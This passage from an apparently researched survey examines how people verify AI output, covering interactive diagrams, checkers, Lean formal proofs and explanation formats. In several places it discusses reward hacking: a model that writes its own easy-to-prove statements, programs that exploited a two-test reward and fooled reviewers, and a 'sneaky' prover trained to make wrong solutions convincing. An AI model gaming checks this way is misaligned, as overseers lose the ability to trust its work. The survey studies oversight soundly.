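Ten of the 12 participants said that the diagram made them more confident in the result, and they found the work less demanding. But they caught only three more errors out of 36 with it, which makes that much extra confidence hard to justify. One participant also worried about details that the diagram did not display. For instance, it shows that the code contains a custom function but not what the function does.

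Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, tested two interfaces that divide an analysis into parts users can inspect and edit, and compared them with an ordinary chatbot interface. One showed the assistant's assumptions and code one step at a time. The other showed all the assumptions, then a plan, then the code. Eighteen people, all proficient in Python, completed two tasks with each of the three interfaces. The researchers chose tasks that the AI failed every time without help, such as finding a brand's best-rated products when the brand had several sub-brands.

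In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants declared a task finished when errors remained. This happened 13 times with the chatbot, ten times with the full plan and eight times with single steps, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants still felt more in control with the two new versions and found checking easier. They may be right, since the experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement, but their impressions aren't evidence that they caught more errors.

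All three versions let people open intermediate tables, and everyone did so. Sometimes the tables didn't help because the code had overwritten them or had calculated the answer in a single step. Some participants then asked the assistant for extra steps whose results they could check. One added an instruction to display a few groups of data to check by hand. A person who can't program could make the same request, though they would have to know which groups to ask for.

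Newer systems use similar displays. For example, Bai, Huang and Li built BobFlow around diagrams of how data moves through an analysis, because intermediate steps are hard to inspect in a chat. But the people who tested *WaitGPT* and the step-by-step versions were mostly comfortable with code, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well a marketing manager would do.

### A check inside the diagram

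A diagram can also show the results of an automatic check, which makes it easy to credit the diagram with what the check found. In *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separates the effect of the diagram from that of the check. ComfyUI is a tool for generating images in which users, and increasingly AI agents, build a program by connecting boxes called nodes. Its editor checks that each connection carries the right general type of data, such as an image, but not whether, for example, a component trained on depth maps is receiving a line drawing. A program with that mistake runs without an error message and produces a plausible but wrong image.

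Ma and colleagues built a checker, ComfyTy, that adds rules about which components work together. It checks the whole diagram against these rules before the program runs, usually in a few milliseconds. If two requirements conflict, it reports the nodes responsible and, where possible, suggests a fix.

Ten people with at least three months' experience of such tools each judged 12 diagrams, eight of them faulty. They always saw the diagram, a description of what it should do, and its output or error message. For half the diagrams, they also saw the checker's report.

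| | Diagram alone | Diagram with report |
|---|---|---|
| Faults located | 14 of 40 (35.0%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |
| Valid repairs chosen | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Correct diagrams recognised as correct | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Both conditions included the diagram, so the improvement came from the report. Experienced users with the diagram alone located only about a third of the faults. The experiment doesn't show whether the diagram helped once the report was available, because nobody saw the report without the diagram. A written list of conflicts might have worked just as well.

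The gain is large partly because the report can identify the faulty part, so the participant mainly has to understand and believe it. The gain also depends on what the checker can detect. ComfyTy raised no false alarms on 765 working diagrams, but it caught only 72 of 108 failures that the researchers rebuilt from users' reports. It caught eight of the 20 failures that had produced no error message, which are the ones people most need help with. An overseer who took a clean report as proof that the diagram worked would miss the other 12. Skitka's students made this kind of omission error when their automated aid failed to announce an event.

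A similar checker for data analyses could catch the duplicated customer, because the rule that each customer should have one row is easy to state. It could not catch the error about employees on leave unless someone had written down who counts as a current employee. Ma and colleagues likewise exclude connections that are compatible but not what the user intended. Automatic checks can do the tedious comparisons, but a person still has to decide whether the analysis answers the question.

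### Why a clean chart can mislead

Many of Virk and Liu's participants wanted graphs and concrete results instead of descriptions of statistical methods. A chief marketing officer complained, "There is no data or illustration to back up the results". A chart would have made some flaws easier to see. For instance, plotting the model's forecasts against actual sales would show the size of the errors much more clearly than a mean squared error of 134 million.

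But a chart of the final totals would not expose the faulty join. Adding up the rows merges the duplicates into one number, which the plotting software then draws correctly, so the axes, labels and bar heights are all consistent. If every customer were in the table twice, even the proportions between the regions would be right, and only the scale would be wrong. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (Fekete, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most visualisation software assumes the data come from a single table, and that hiding the joins behind that table can introduce subtle errors.

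People who program for a living or for research may also trust charts too readily. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, September 2026) analyzed 506 researchers' accounts of using AI to write code. About 53% said they had run the code, 19% had read it and 16% had looked at a chart or other visual output. Only 2.8% mentioned automated tests, and 2.0% had asked a colleague to review the work.

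Of the 100 researchers who had used AI to make a chart, 56 said they checked the chart by looking at it, and several treated that as nearly enough. One wrote, of code for plots, "I probably accept it immediately". This is reasonable if the task was to change the colours, as it often was, but riskier if the same code also filtered or combined the data. Researchers making charts were also somewhat more confident that they could evaluate the AI's output, with an average rating of 4.32 out of 5, compared with 4.07 for everyone else.

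People's general confidence was not reliably related to which checking methods they reported or how many they used, but it rose with their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task. The accounts date from the summer of 2025 and describe what people remembered doing, so they may leave out some checks. They also don't show whether the code was right.

A few researchers tested the calculation on data whose answer they already knew. One made two small files of invented data, worked out the result and ran the AI's code on them. Someone who can't program could do this with a spreadsheet and the same assistant, as long as the assistant reruns the same code instead of writing a new program for the small file. Four invented orders would be enough to expose the faulty join, but only if the person thought to list one customer twice.

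## Formal proofs checked by computer

Running a calculation on four made-up orders shows only how it handles those four. A formal proof can cover every case, because it derives its conclusion from stated assumptions by rules of logic that a computer can check. Mathematicians and programmers write such proofs with a proof assistant, a program with its own language for definitions, statements and proofs. The overseer no longer has to follow the argument, even if it fills millions of lines, but someone still has to read the statement being proved and decide whether it means what was intended.

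### What the computer checks

Lean is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that the kernel is independent of whatever generated the proof. Overseers therefore get a check that doesn't depend on the AI, even if an AI assistant wrote every line. The kernel rejects invalid steps however persuasive they are, so training an assistant to sound convincing doesn't help it pass the check.

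Lean allows shortcuts. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing piece of proof, and anything that depends on it remains unproved. The command `native_decide` relies on a compiler for part of the check, and people have found compiler bugs that could let a false proof through. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, so readers don't have to search for these shortcuts themselves. Lean's kernel has also had a bug, but de Moura, who created Lean, points out that users can export a proof and check it with a separate program.

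Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI wrote in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog, that his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the proof. He declined to vouch for it until it compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

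### A statement and a near miss

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. In Lean, with its mathematics library Mathlib loaded, the theorem and a short proof can look like this:

```lean
theorem primes_never_run_out :
    ∀ n : ℕ,
    ∃ p : ℕ,
    p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  intro n
  obtain ⟨p, larger, prime⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n + 1)
  exact ⟨p, larger, prime⟩
```

The next version has the same name and differs by one symbol in the statement. It is also provable, but it is not Euclid's theorem.

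```lean
theorem primes_never_run_out :
    ∀ n : ℕ,
    ∃ p : ℕ,
    p > n → Nat.Prime p := by
  intro n
  exact ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

| Line | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| `theorem …` | A name, with no effect on the meaning | The same |
| `∀ n : ℕ,` | For every whole number n, from 0 upwards, | The same |
| `∃ p : ℕ,` | there is a whole number p such that | The same |
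| `p > n …` | p is greater than n **and** p is prime | **if** p is greater than n, **then** p is prime |
| After `:= by` | Takes a prime above n from a library theorem | Chooses p = 0 |

One way to state formally that there are infinitely many primes is to require, for every natural number n, a number p that is both larger than n and prime. Suppose the statement instead requires p to be prime only if p is larger than n. Choosing p = 0 then always works, because 0 is never larger than n, so the statement would be true even if 7 were the last prime.

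A reader who can't follow either proof can still check what each statement implies. The first implies that there is a prime above a million, and the second does not. The reader can also replace `Nat.Prime` with a property that no number has. The second statement is still true after this change, so its truth doesn't depend on which numbers are prime.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this kind of mistake as one that triggers no noisy failure and leaves a theorem that is true but off target. The kernel can't help, because turning an English sentence into a formal one creates nothing for it to check. In a university lecture, Naskręcki (2026), in *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6*, warns that a green checkmark can therefore certify the wrong theorem.

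Some misstatements are discovered because they make a theorem false, which stops anyone who tries to prove it. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the theorem is false if stated for all natural numbers. That statement is well-formed in Lean, but nobody can prove it. An error that instead makes a theorem easier to prove will go unnoticed unless someone reads the statement carefully.

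The mistake may also be in a definition. De Moura defines a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and then states that the square of an odd number is odd. If k could be a fraction, every whole number would count as odd, including 4, which equals 2 × 1.5 + 1. The theorem would have the same wording and would still be provable. So an overseer has to read the definitions as well as the theorem.

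How long a formal statement takes to read depends mostly on which concepts the library already defines. Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions, and Buzzard considers them trustworthy because human experts check them carefully. A statement that uses only those definitions may take a few minutes to read. But Mathlib lacks many advanced concepts. At the time of Buzzard's post, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 extra lines, not counting any proof.

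### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

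None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. Buzzard says around 45% of manuscripts did, though his count of 290 would make it 40%. If someone had formalized the faulty argument, Lean's kernel would have rejected the wrong sign. But the withdrawals are hardly evidence that papers with code are more reliable, because all three stem from one error, and a random error would fall in a paper without code more than half the time. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the formal proofs.

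OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that included proof repairs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

In around 38 of the 290 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the accompanying code instead proves one of the paper's corollaries, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. But an overseer who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that the main theorem had been checked would be wrong about one time in eight, even if no line of the code were false.

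Mathematicians can prevent this misunderstanding by listing what they have formalized. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) does this in an appendix. Lean has checked the main theorem as stated and another theorem in a slightly different form, with a bound on one quantity replaced by a bound on another. The formal version of a third theorem omits its last clause, and a statement about probability has not been formalized. The list takes a minute to read, and anyone can check it against the code.

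### An old gap in the classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem sorts all finite simple groups into several infinite families and 26 exceptions, known as sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved the theorem in more than 500 articles totalling some 15,000 pages.

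In October 2026 Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the formalization exposed many mistakes in the published work. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that the classification depends on.

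Cook (2026) explains the term "unbalanced group" in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. For a group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. An involution is an element t, other than the identity, that gives the identity when applied twice. Its centralizer, C(t), is the set of elements g for which gt = tg. G is unbalanced if O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G) for some involution t.

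The 120 rearrangements of five cards form an unbalanced group. Let t swap the first two cards. Twelve rearrangements commute with t, and they form the subgroup C(t). Each one either swaps the first two cards or leaves them in place, and rearranges the other three in any way. The largest normal subgroup of odd size in C(t), written O(C(t)), consists of the three rotations of the last three cards, including the identity. The full group's only normal subgroup of odd size contains just the identity, so it does not contain O(C(t)).

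The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies unbalanced groups. Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news account, attributes the proof to Walter and names one counterexample, PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to close the gap, using a new theorem that builds on Solomon's 1976 work.

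When Lean rejects a proof, a step is missing or wrong, but the conclusion may still be true, as it was for both the theorem and the classification. An overseer who treated every rejection as a disproof would raise many false alarms.

This is probably the best evidence so far that formal representation exposes errors that readers miss in prose. The flawed assertion had been in print for 40 years, and other mathematicians relied on the result. The comparison is uneven, however, because few people would have reread the 1986 proof line by line, while the AI agents had to justify every step. The errors were also made by humans, so the case shows how formalization can expose errors in a plausible prose argument, whoever wrote it.

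The formal statement of the classification has not had the same scrutiny. Buzzard reports that the file containing it draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. A human checker would need to read only about 5,600 of those lines, which hold the definitions that matter, including those of all the sporadic groups. That is roughly one line for every 7,700 in the whole project, but at a minute a line, reading them would still take more than 90 hours. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

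He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, the classification would be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. That argument is good, but it only catches definitions that leave out a real group. A definition loose enough to admit extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove. A very loose definition seems unlikely, because the proof would then hardly need 43 million lines, but only a reader can rule out a slightly loose one.

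Errors in definitions could also spread. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven formalization experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A faulty definition in a shared library could do this, because later theorems would inherit the fault and the kernel would accept them.

### Who writes the statement

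A formal statement is a specification, and its value as a check depends on who wrote it. Axiom's tool translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and looks for a proof, which a separate checker then verifies, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). The checker's verdict is independent of the AI, but the AI writes the translation. If a developer rewarded a model whenever Lean accepted its proof, and also let the model write the statements, the model could most easily earn the reward by writing statements that were easy to prove. Nothing suggests that Axiom's system does this, but the two-test reward in Wen's programming experiment had a similar weakness, and programs that exploited it fooled reviewers.

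In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of online discussions among users of the Lean proof assistant, Tomas Skrivan looked into a claim about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. He traced it to a public formal statement of the problem, which he remembered as mostly AI-generated. After reading the statement's definition of a solution, he concluded that the definition was probably wrong.

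In the other episode, Austin Hatfield's benchmark credited Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, with solving an open problem. The result puzzled him because the model was good at Lean but, as he put it in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, "not THAT good". After other users pointed out faults in his setup, he withdrew the claim and removed the problem. Surprise at a result was a useful sign of error in February 2026, but it is a much weaker one now that AI systems regularly solve open problems.

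Several tools keep an AI from changing the statement it was asked to prove. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) recommends putting the theorem statements in a separate folder and checking the finished proofs against them with two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator. With Comparator, a person can first write a challenge file that contains the statement and a `sorry` where the proof should go. The program then compares the statement in the AI's file with the one in the challenge and runs the proof through the kernel again. The comparison would fail if an assistant had changed "and" to "if … then" in Euclid's theorem, but the proof would pass if the challenge already contained that mistake.

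The remaining tools make the statement easier to judge.

| Tool or practice | How it helps a reader |
|---|---|
| VibeRegistry, a list of AI-formalized projects | Records which experts have approved a statement |
| Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems | People review each problem before any AI attempts it, and most need at most a page of new definitions |
| Challenge files that use only Mathlib | The reader doesn't have to check an unfamiliar library |
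| gonzalgo, a program listed on Reservoir | Traces an assumption back from a theorem and shows whether it entered through the statement or the proof |

The leaderboard's rule about definitions may help most, because it limits how much anyone has to read. It also excludes theorems like the classification, which need thousands of lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't have.

None of these projects has measured how well people spot a bad statement. Buzzard thinks that a mathematician who knows Lean would typically see the problem with his two-line version of Fermat's theorem. His count of 38 files in 290 measures how often theorems were missing, not how often they were misstated or how often readers caught the errors. An experiment could mix faithful statements with near misses like the one about primes and ask readers to find the near misses. Virk and Liu's business users were worse at noticing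 omissions than at spotting faulty logic, so a missing condition would probably be harder to find than a wrong symbol.

### Proofs about software

People can also prove that programs have certain properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use, for example to open images. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

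The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program will finish normally, without a crash, an illegal use of memory or a failed assertion (a check programmers wrote into the code).

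No amount of testing could establish the property. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs of just eight bytes, and trying a billion per second would take 585 years. Trying to prove the property also revealed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and Claude had to fix some of them before the proofs would succeed.

A specification this general avoids much of the trouble with mathematical statements. "The program does not crash" means the same for an image library as for a spreadsheet library, so experts can study one formal version closely and use it 239 times. However, the specification covers little of what each library is for, and whoever uses the code must answer several questions that its conditions leave open.

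| Condition | What a person still has to find out |
|---|---|
| The test program is single-threaded, so it does one thing at a time | Whether the product runs several tasks at once that could change the same memory |
| The input is under 64 megabytes | Whether anything keeps larger files out |
| The proof covers 239 entry points | Whether the product uses functions that the test programs never call |
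| The program runs on a model of a RISC-V chip and Linux | Whether the real machine behaves like the model |
| The program does not crash | Whether its answer is right |

Suppose a company uses one of the image libraries on a website that accepts photographs of up to 100 megabytes, handles many uploads at once and runs on Intel chips. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover this website. One line of code could reject files of 64 megabytes or more, but the other gaps are harder to close.

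Claude proved its results about compiled code, the instructions that the chip carries out, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The proof does not apply to the library compiled for an Intel chip, because the instructions are different. It is still good evidence about that version, since many crashes come from mistakes in the source code, which both versions share. An engineer would have to decide whether that evidence is enough. For simultaneous uploads, the engineer would also need to know whether the tasks share memory, because tasks that do can interfere with each other in ways that never occur when they run one at a time.

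A program can meet every stated condition and still do the wrong thing. For example, a function that accepts every password would satisfy a guarantee that it never crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this kind, in which software breaks implicit rules about how it should work. These errors rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. To prove that a program has none of them, someone would first have to write the rules down. An AI assistant could draft the rules, and an overseer could easily check a draft about passwords. For a tax calculation or a hospital's dosing software, checking the rules could take an expert longer than reading the code.

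## The same reasoning shown as text, steps, code or a graph

Most AI reasoning doesn't come with a formal proof, so a person has to read it to find any faulty step. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the format of the reasoning affects how many errors people find. They showed 125 students AI solutions to school arithmetic problems as plain text, interactive steps, code-like lines or a graph. Few experiments come as close to changing only the format while keeping the reasoning the same.

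### One wrong solution in four formats

One of the problems is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with tiles six inches square. The floor measures 60 by 120 inches, or 5 by 10 feet, so the answer is 50 square feet.

Suppose an AI forgets to convert the length to feet. In plain text, its solution might look like this:

> The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, which is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet. The length is 20 × 6 = 120. The area is therefore 5 × 120 = 600 square feet.

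The interactive text format keeps the prose but displays one step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth. The problem and a summary of its figures stay on the left, and each quantity has its own colour throughout.

| Summary of the problem | Step 3 of 4 |
|---|---|
| Width 10 tiles, length 20 tiles, tile 6 inches | The length is 20 × 6 = 120. |

The code-like format gives each step a line:

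```
width_in  = 10 * 6                 # 60
width_ft  = width_in / 12          # 5
length_in = 20 * 6                 # 120
area      = width_ft * length_in   # 600
```

The graph joins the quantities with arrows:

```
10 tiles ── × 6 ──> 60 in ── ÷ 12 ──> 5 ft ──┐

├── × ──> 600 sq ft
20 tiles ── × 6 ──> 120 in ──────────────────┘
```

The graph makes this error easy to see because it shows a division by 12 for the width but not for the length. The code also reveals it, but only because the variable names include the units. A reader of the prose has to notice that the 120 has no unit.

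Another mistake gives the same wrong answer without making the graph look irregular. The AI could multiply 60 by 120 to get 7,200 square inches, then divide by 12 instead of 144. The graph would show width and length handled the same way, so only a reader who knows how many square inches are in a square foot would notice the error.

### What the students caught

The problems came from GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems. Other researchers had planted nine kinds of error in the solutions, such as miscalculations, missing steps and faulty unit conversions. A language model produced all four formats from the same labelled version of each solution. Each student judged ten solutions, nine of them wrong, in a single format and with no time limit. Students who called a solution wrong also had to say which step was faulty.

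| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three new formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. They did not differ significantly in the share of solutions judged correctly, and no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test result (p = 0.004) for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying error.

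The share judged correctly is not a hit rate. A student who called every solution wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, which is higher than any group's average. The score combines two things:

score = 0.9 × hit rate + 0.1 × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The hit rate must have been between 71% and 82% with plain text and between 84% and 95% with the graph, whatever the false-alarm rates were, so the students with the graph flagged more of the wrong solutions. It is less certain that they were better at telling wrong solutions from right ones, because Zhou and colleagues plot accuracy on the correct solutions but do not give false-alarm rates. If those rates were 10% with plain text and 30% with the graph, d′ would be 1.85 with plain text and 1.67 with the graph, making the graph the worse display. With about 31 students in each group and one correct solution per student, a difference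 of six students would produce that gap in false-alarm rates.

The students' ability to locate errors is better evidence for the graph, because someone who simply flags more solutions still has to guess which of four to seven steps is wrong. The graph's advantage over plain text was 19 points for locating errors, compared with 12 on the overall score. Some of the 19 points may reflect the fact that a display that separates the steps also makes it easier to name the right one.

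Students with the new formats tended to do better on most of the nine kinds of error, but none of these differences was significant. The bathroom example suggests that a graph should help more with a missing step than with a wrong conversion factor. Testing that would take far more than 31 judgments per format for each kind of error.

### Notation or extra features

The new formats had several features that plain text lacked, including the summary, the colours, and the problem and reasoning side by side. Comparing them with plain text therefore tests these features and the notation together. Interactive text and the graph had the same extra features, so the difference between those two, which was 5.0 points and not significant, is a fairer test of notation. The other 7.1 points of the graph's lead over plain text appeared with the reasoning still in prose, so a designer might get much of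 the benefit by putting a summary of the problem beside an ordinary paragraph.

The students also had unusually good reasons to look hard, because nearly every solution they saw was wrong and they had to point to the fault. They could solve the problems themselves in about a minute, which an overseer of more advanced work often can't do. The errors were not designed to escape notice, and the four versions of each solution contained the same reasoning. An assistant that graphs its own reasoning could leave out a doubtful step and still produce a graph that looks complete.

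### Highlights that made wrong answers convincing

Zhou and colleagues took the idea for their colours from an experiment in which highlighting made people miss more errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models repeat each question with its key facts marked, then mark the same facts in the answer. Software turned the marks into matching colours. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with two minutes per answer. The answers came from a pool in which half were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

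| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (hit rate) | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Correct answers flagged (false-alarm rate) | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) calculated from these rates | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Average time | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |

Students with highlights accepted more answers of both kinds, and their sensitivity was somewhat lower. The time limit may explain some of the difference. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the answer as flagged. This probably happened more often in the slower group, which would have raised its flagging rates for both kinds of answer.

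They argue that highlights still help overall because language models are right much more than half the time, and estimate that highlights would raise the share of correct verdicts by about 3.3 points across 17 sets of questions. The rates in the table imply that highlights produce more correct verdicts whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But that calculation treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 answers, highlights would prevent about 51 false alarms and let through about 17 more errors. At that accuracy, an overseer would be better off without highlights if a missed error did more than three times as much harm as a false alarm.

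The colours let a reader see where a number came from, but not what the model overlooked or whether it calculated correctly. Two of the answers that fooled students contained such errors. One question asked how many field goals an American footballer had kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted two and answered "2". In the other answer, the model highlighted the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097.

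It is not clear why colours accompanied better checking in one experiment and worse checking in the other. The first group of students may have kept searching because they had to name the faulty step, had no time limit, or were shown many errors. Testing the graph with mostly correct solutions would help show which result is the better guide to ordinary use.

### Experts and pictures of a database search

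Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, found that experts, like students, trust a neat display. Students might do so because they know too little about the subject. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as a network, for example by linking a film to its director. The team's system, LinkQ, uses a language model to translate a question into a formal database query, then draws the query as a small graph so that users can check it before running it. Another diagram highlights the stage the system has reached.

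Fourteen practitioners used LinkQ while thinking aloud, and eight of them rated themselves highly experienced with knowledge graphs. The researchers warned everyone that the system made mistakes, demonstrated an unexpected result, and included questions that it tended to get wrong. Participants still often trusted wrong answers. Those who knew knowledge graphs studied the drawing of the query and tended to believe the result if the drawing resembled the query they would have written. One was certain, before running the query, that the answer would be correct.

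Participants also explained away strange results. LinkQ wrongly found no security flaws in Google Chrome, and a participant reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none. When LinkQ reported that *Gladiator* had won the Oscar for best picture in 2023, another participant wondered whether the recent sequel had won.

The drawing can expose a query for the wrong relationship, such as a film's director instead of its cast, but not whether the database has the relevant record. The stage diagram gives even less to check, since it shows that the system has searched but not whether it searched for the right thing. It was the participants' favourite feature, and Li and colleagues think it probably did the most to create false confidence. But they had no comparison group without the diagrams, so they can't show that the diagrams caused the false confidence.

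Besides using the diagrams, seven participants opened the database entries behind an answer, and five looked up related facts. For instance, when LinkQ named a singer as the band member who had appeared in a certain film, participants checked the film's cast list and the band's membership. These checks took longer than looking at a diagram but could turn up facts that contradicted the answer.

People can place the same trust in tables. In a small preliminary study for *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026), five students checked a chatbot's claims about food and disease against tables of the terms it had recognised and the facts it had retrieved. The researchers had introduced errors, such as swapping positive and negative correlations. They saw students trust the structured evidence too much and stick to the chatbot's answer. Omissions were also easy to miss, because if the system failed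 to recognise "spinach" in a question about spinach and gout, the only sign was a missing row.

Lee and colleagues then built a system that shows the evidence before the answer and lets users correct the retrieved evidence. Six people with experience in food science used it to trace discrepancies to their source. They could not check for facts that were missing from both that evidence and their own knowledge.

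### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest why some displays reduce overreliance and others do not. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. An explanation should therefore help if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

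Many earlier experiments did not meet this condition. In one, people judged the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the explanation meant estimating the calories in each ingredient and adding them up, which was about as much work as judging the whole meal.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people relied on the AI's wrong answers as much with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where working out the route alone took more effort, the explanation reduced this overreliance. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further, and so did a larger payment for correct answers. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze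 was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand.

Overreliance is therefore partly a choice that designers and employers can influence. But a maze suits this approach unusually well, because a drawn path is easy to check. The highlights that Nguyen and colleagues tested saved students 15 seconds per answer, so a designer who measured only time would have judged them a success, but students caught fewer errors. Matching colours made an answer quicker to read, but a student still had to redo the sum or reread the passage to verify it.

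### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also keep the same format and train the model to write more clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, an OpenAI study, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a solution legible if people can follow it well enough to spot any errors. They first trained a model only to get the right answers to school arithmetic problems. Its accuracy was high, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge.

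They then added a smaller model, the verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The larger model, the prover, earns a reward for convincing the verifier, and switches between a helpful role, in which its solutions must be correct, and a "sneaky" role, in which they must be wrong. The verifier trains on the results, the prover trains against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats.

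The reward r(v, q) depends on the verifier's score, v, and on whether the solution suits the prover's role. If it does, q is 1, and otherwise q is 0. The reward has to satisfy two rules:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

The first rule always gives a helpful prover a higher reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores low than for a wrong one that it scores high. Persuasiveness affects the reward only among solutions that fit the prover's role. The two-test reward in Wen's programming experiment had no such safeguard.

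As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. This is partly encouraging, because the training used only a machine verifier and its effects still carried over to human readers. But the helpful solutions were also becoming correct more often, and the sneaky role rewarded wrong ones. The same pattern would therefore appear if people simply accepted more solutions of every kind, as the students with highlights did. The sneaky results also show that training can make errors harder for people to see, even in simple problems.

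The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method also needs problems with known answers. It grades only the final answer, so flawed reasoning that reaches the right number counts as correct. Chemistry models similarly gave false reasons for correct molecules.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

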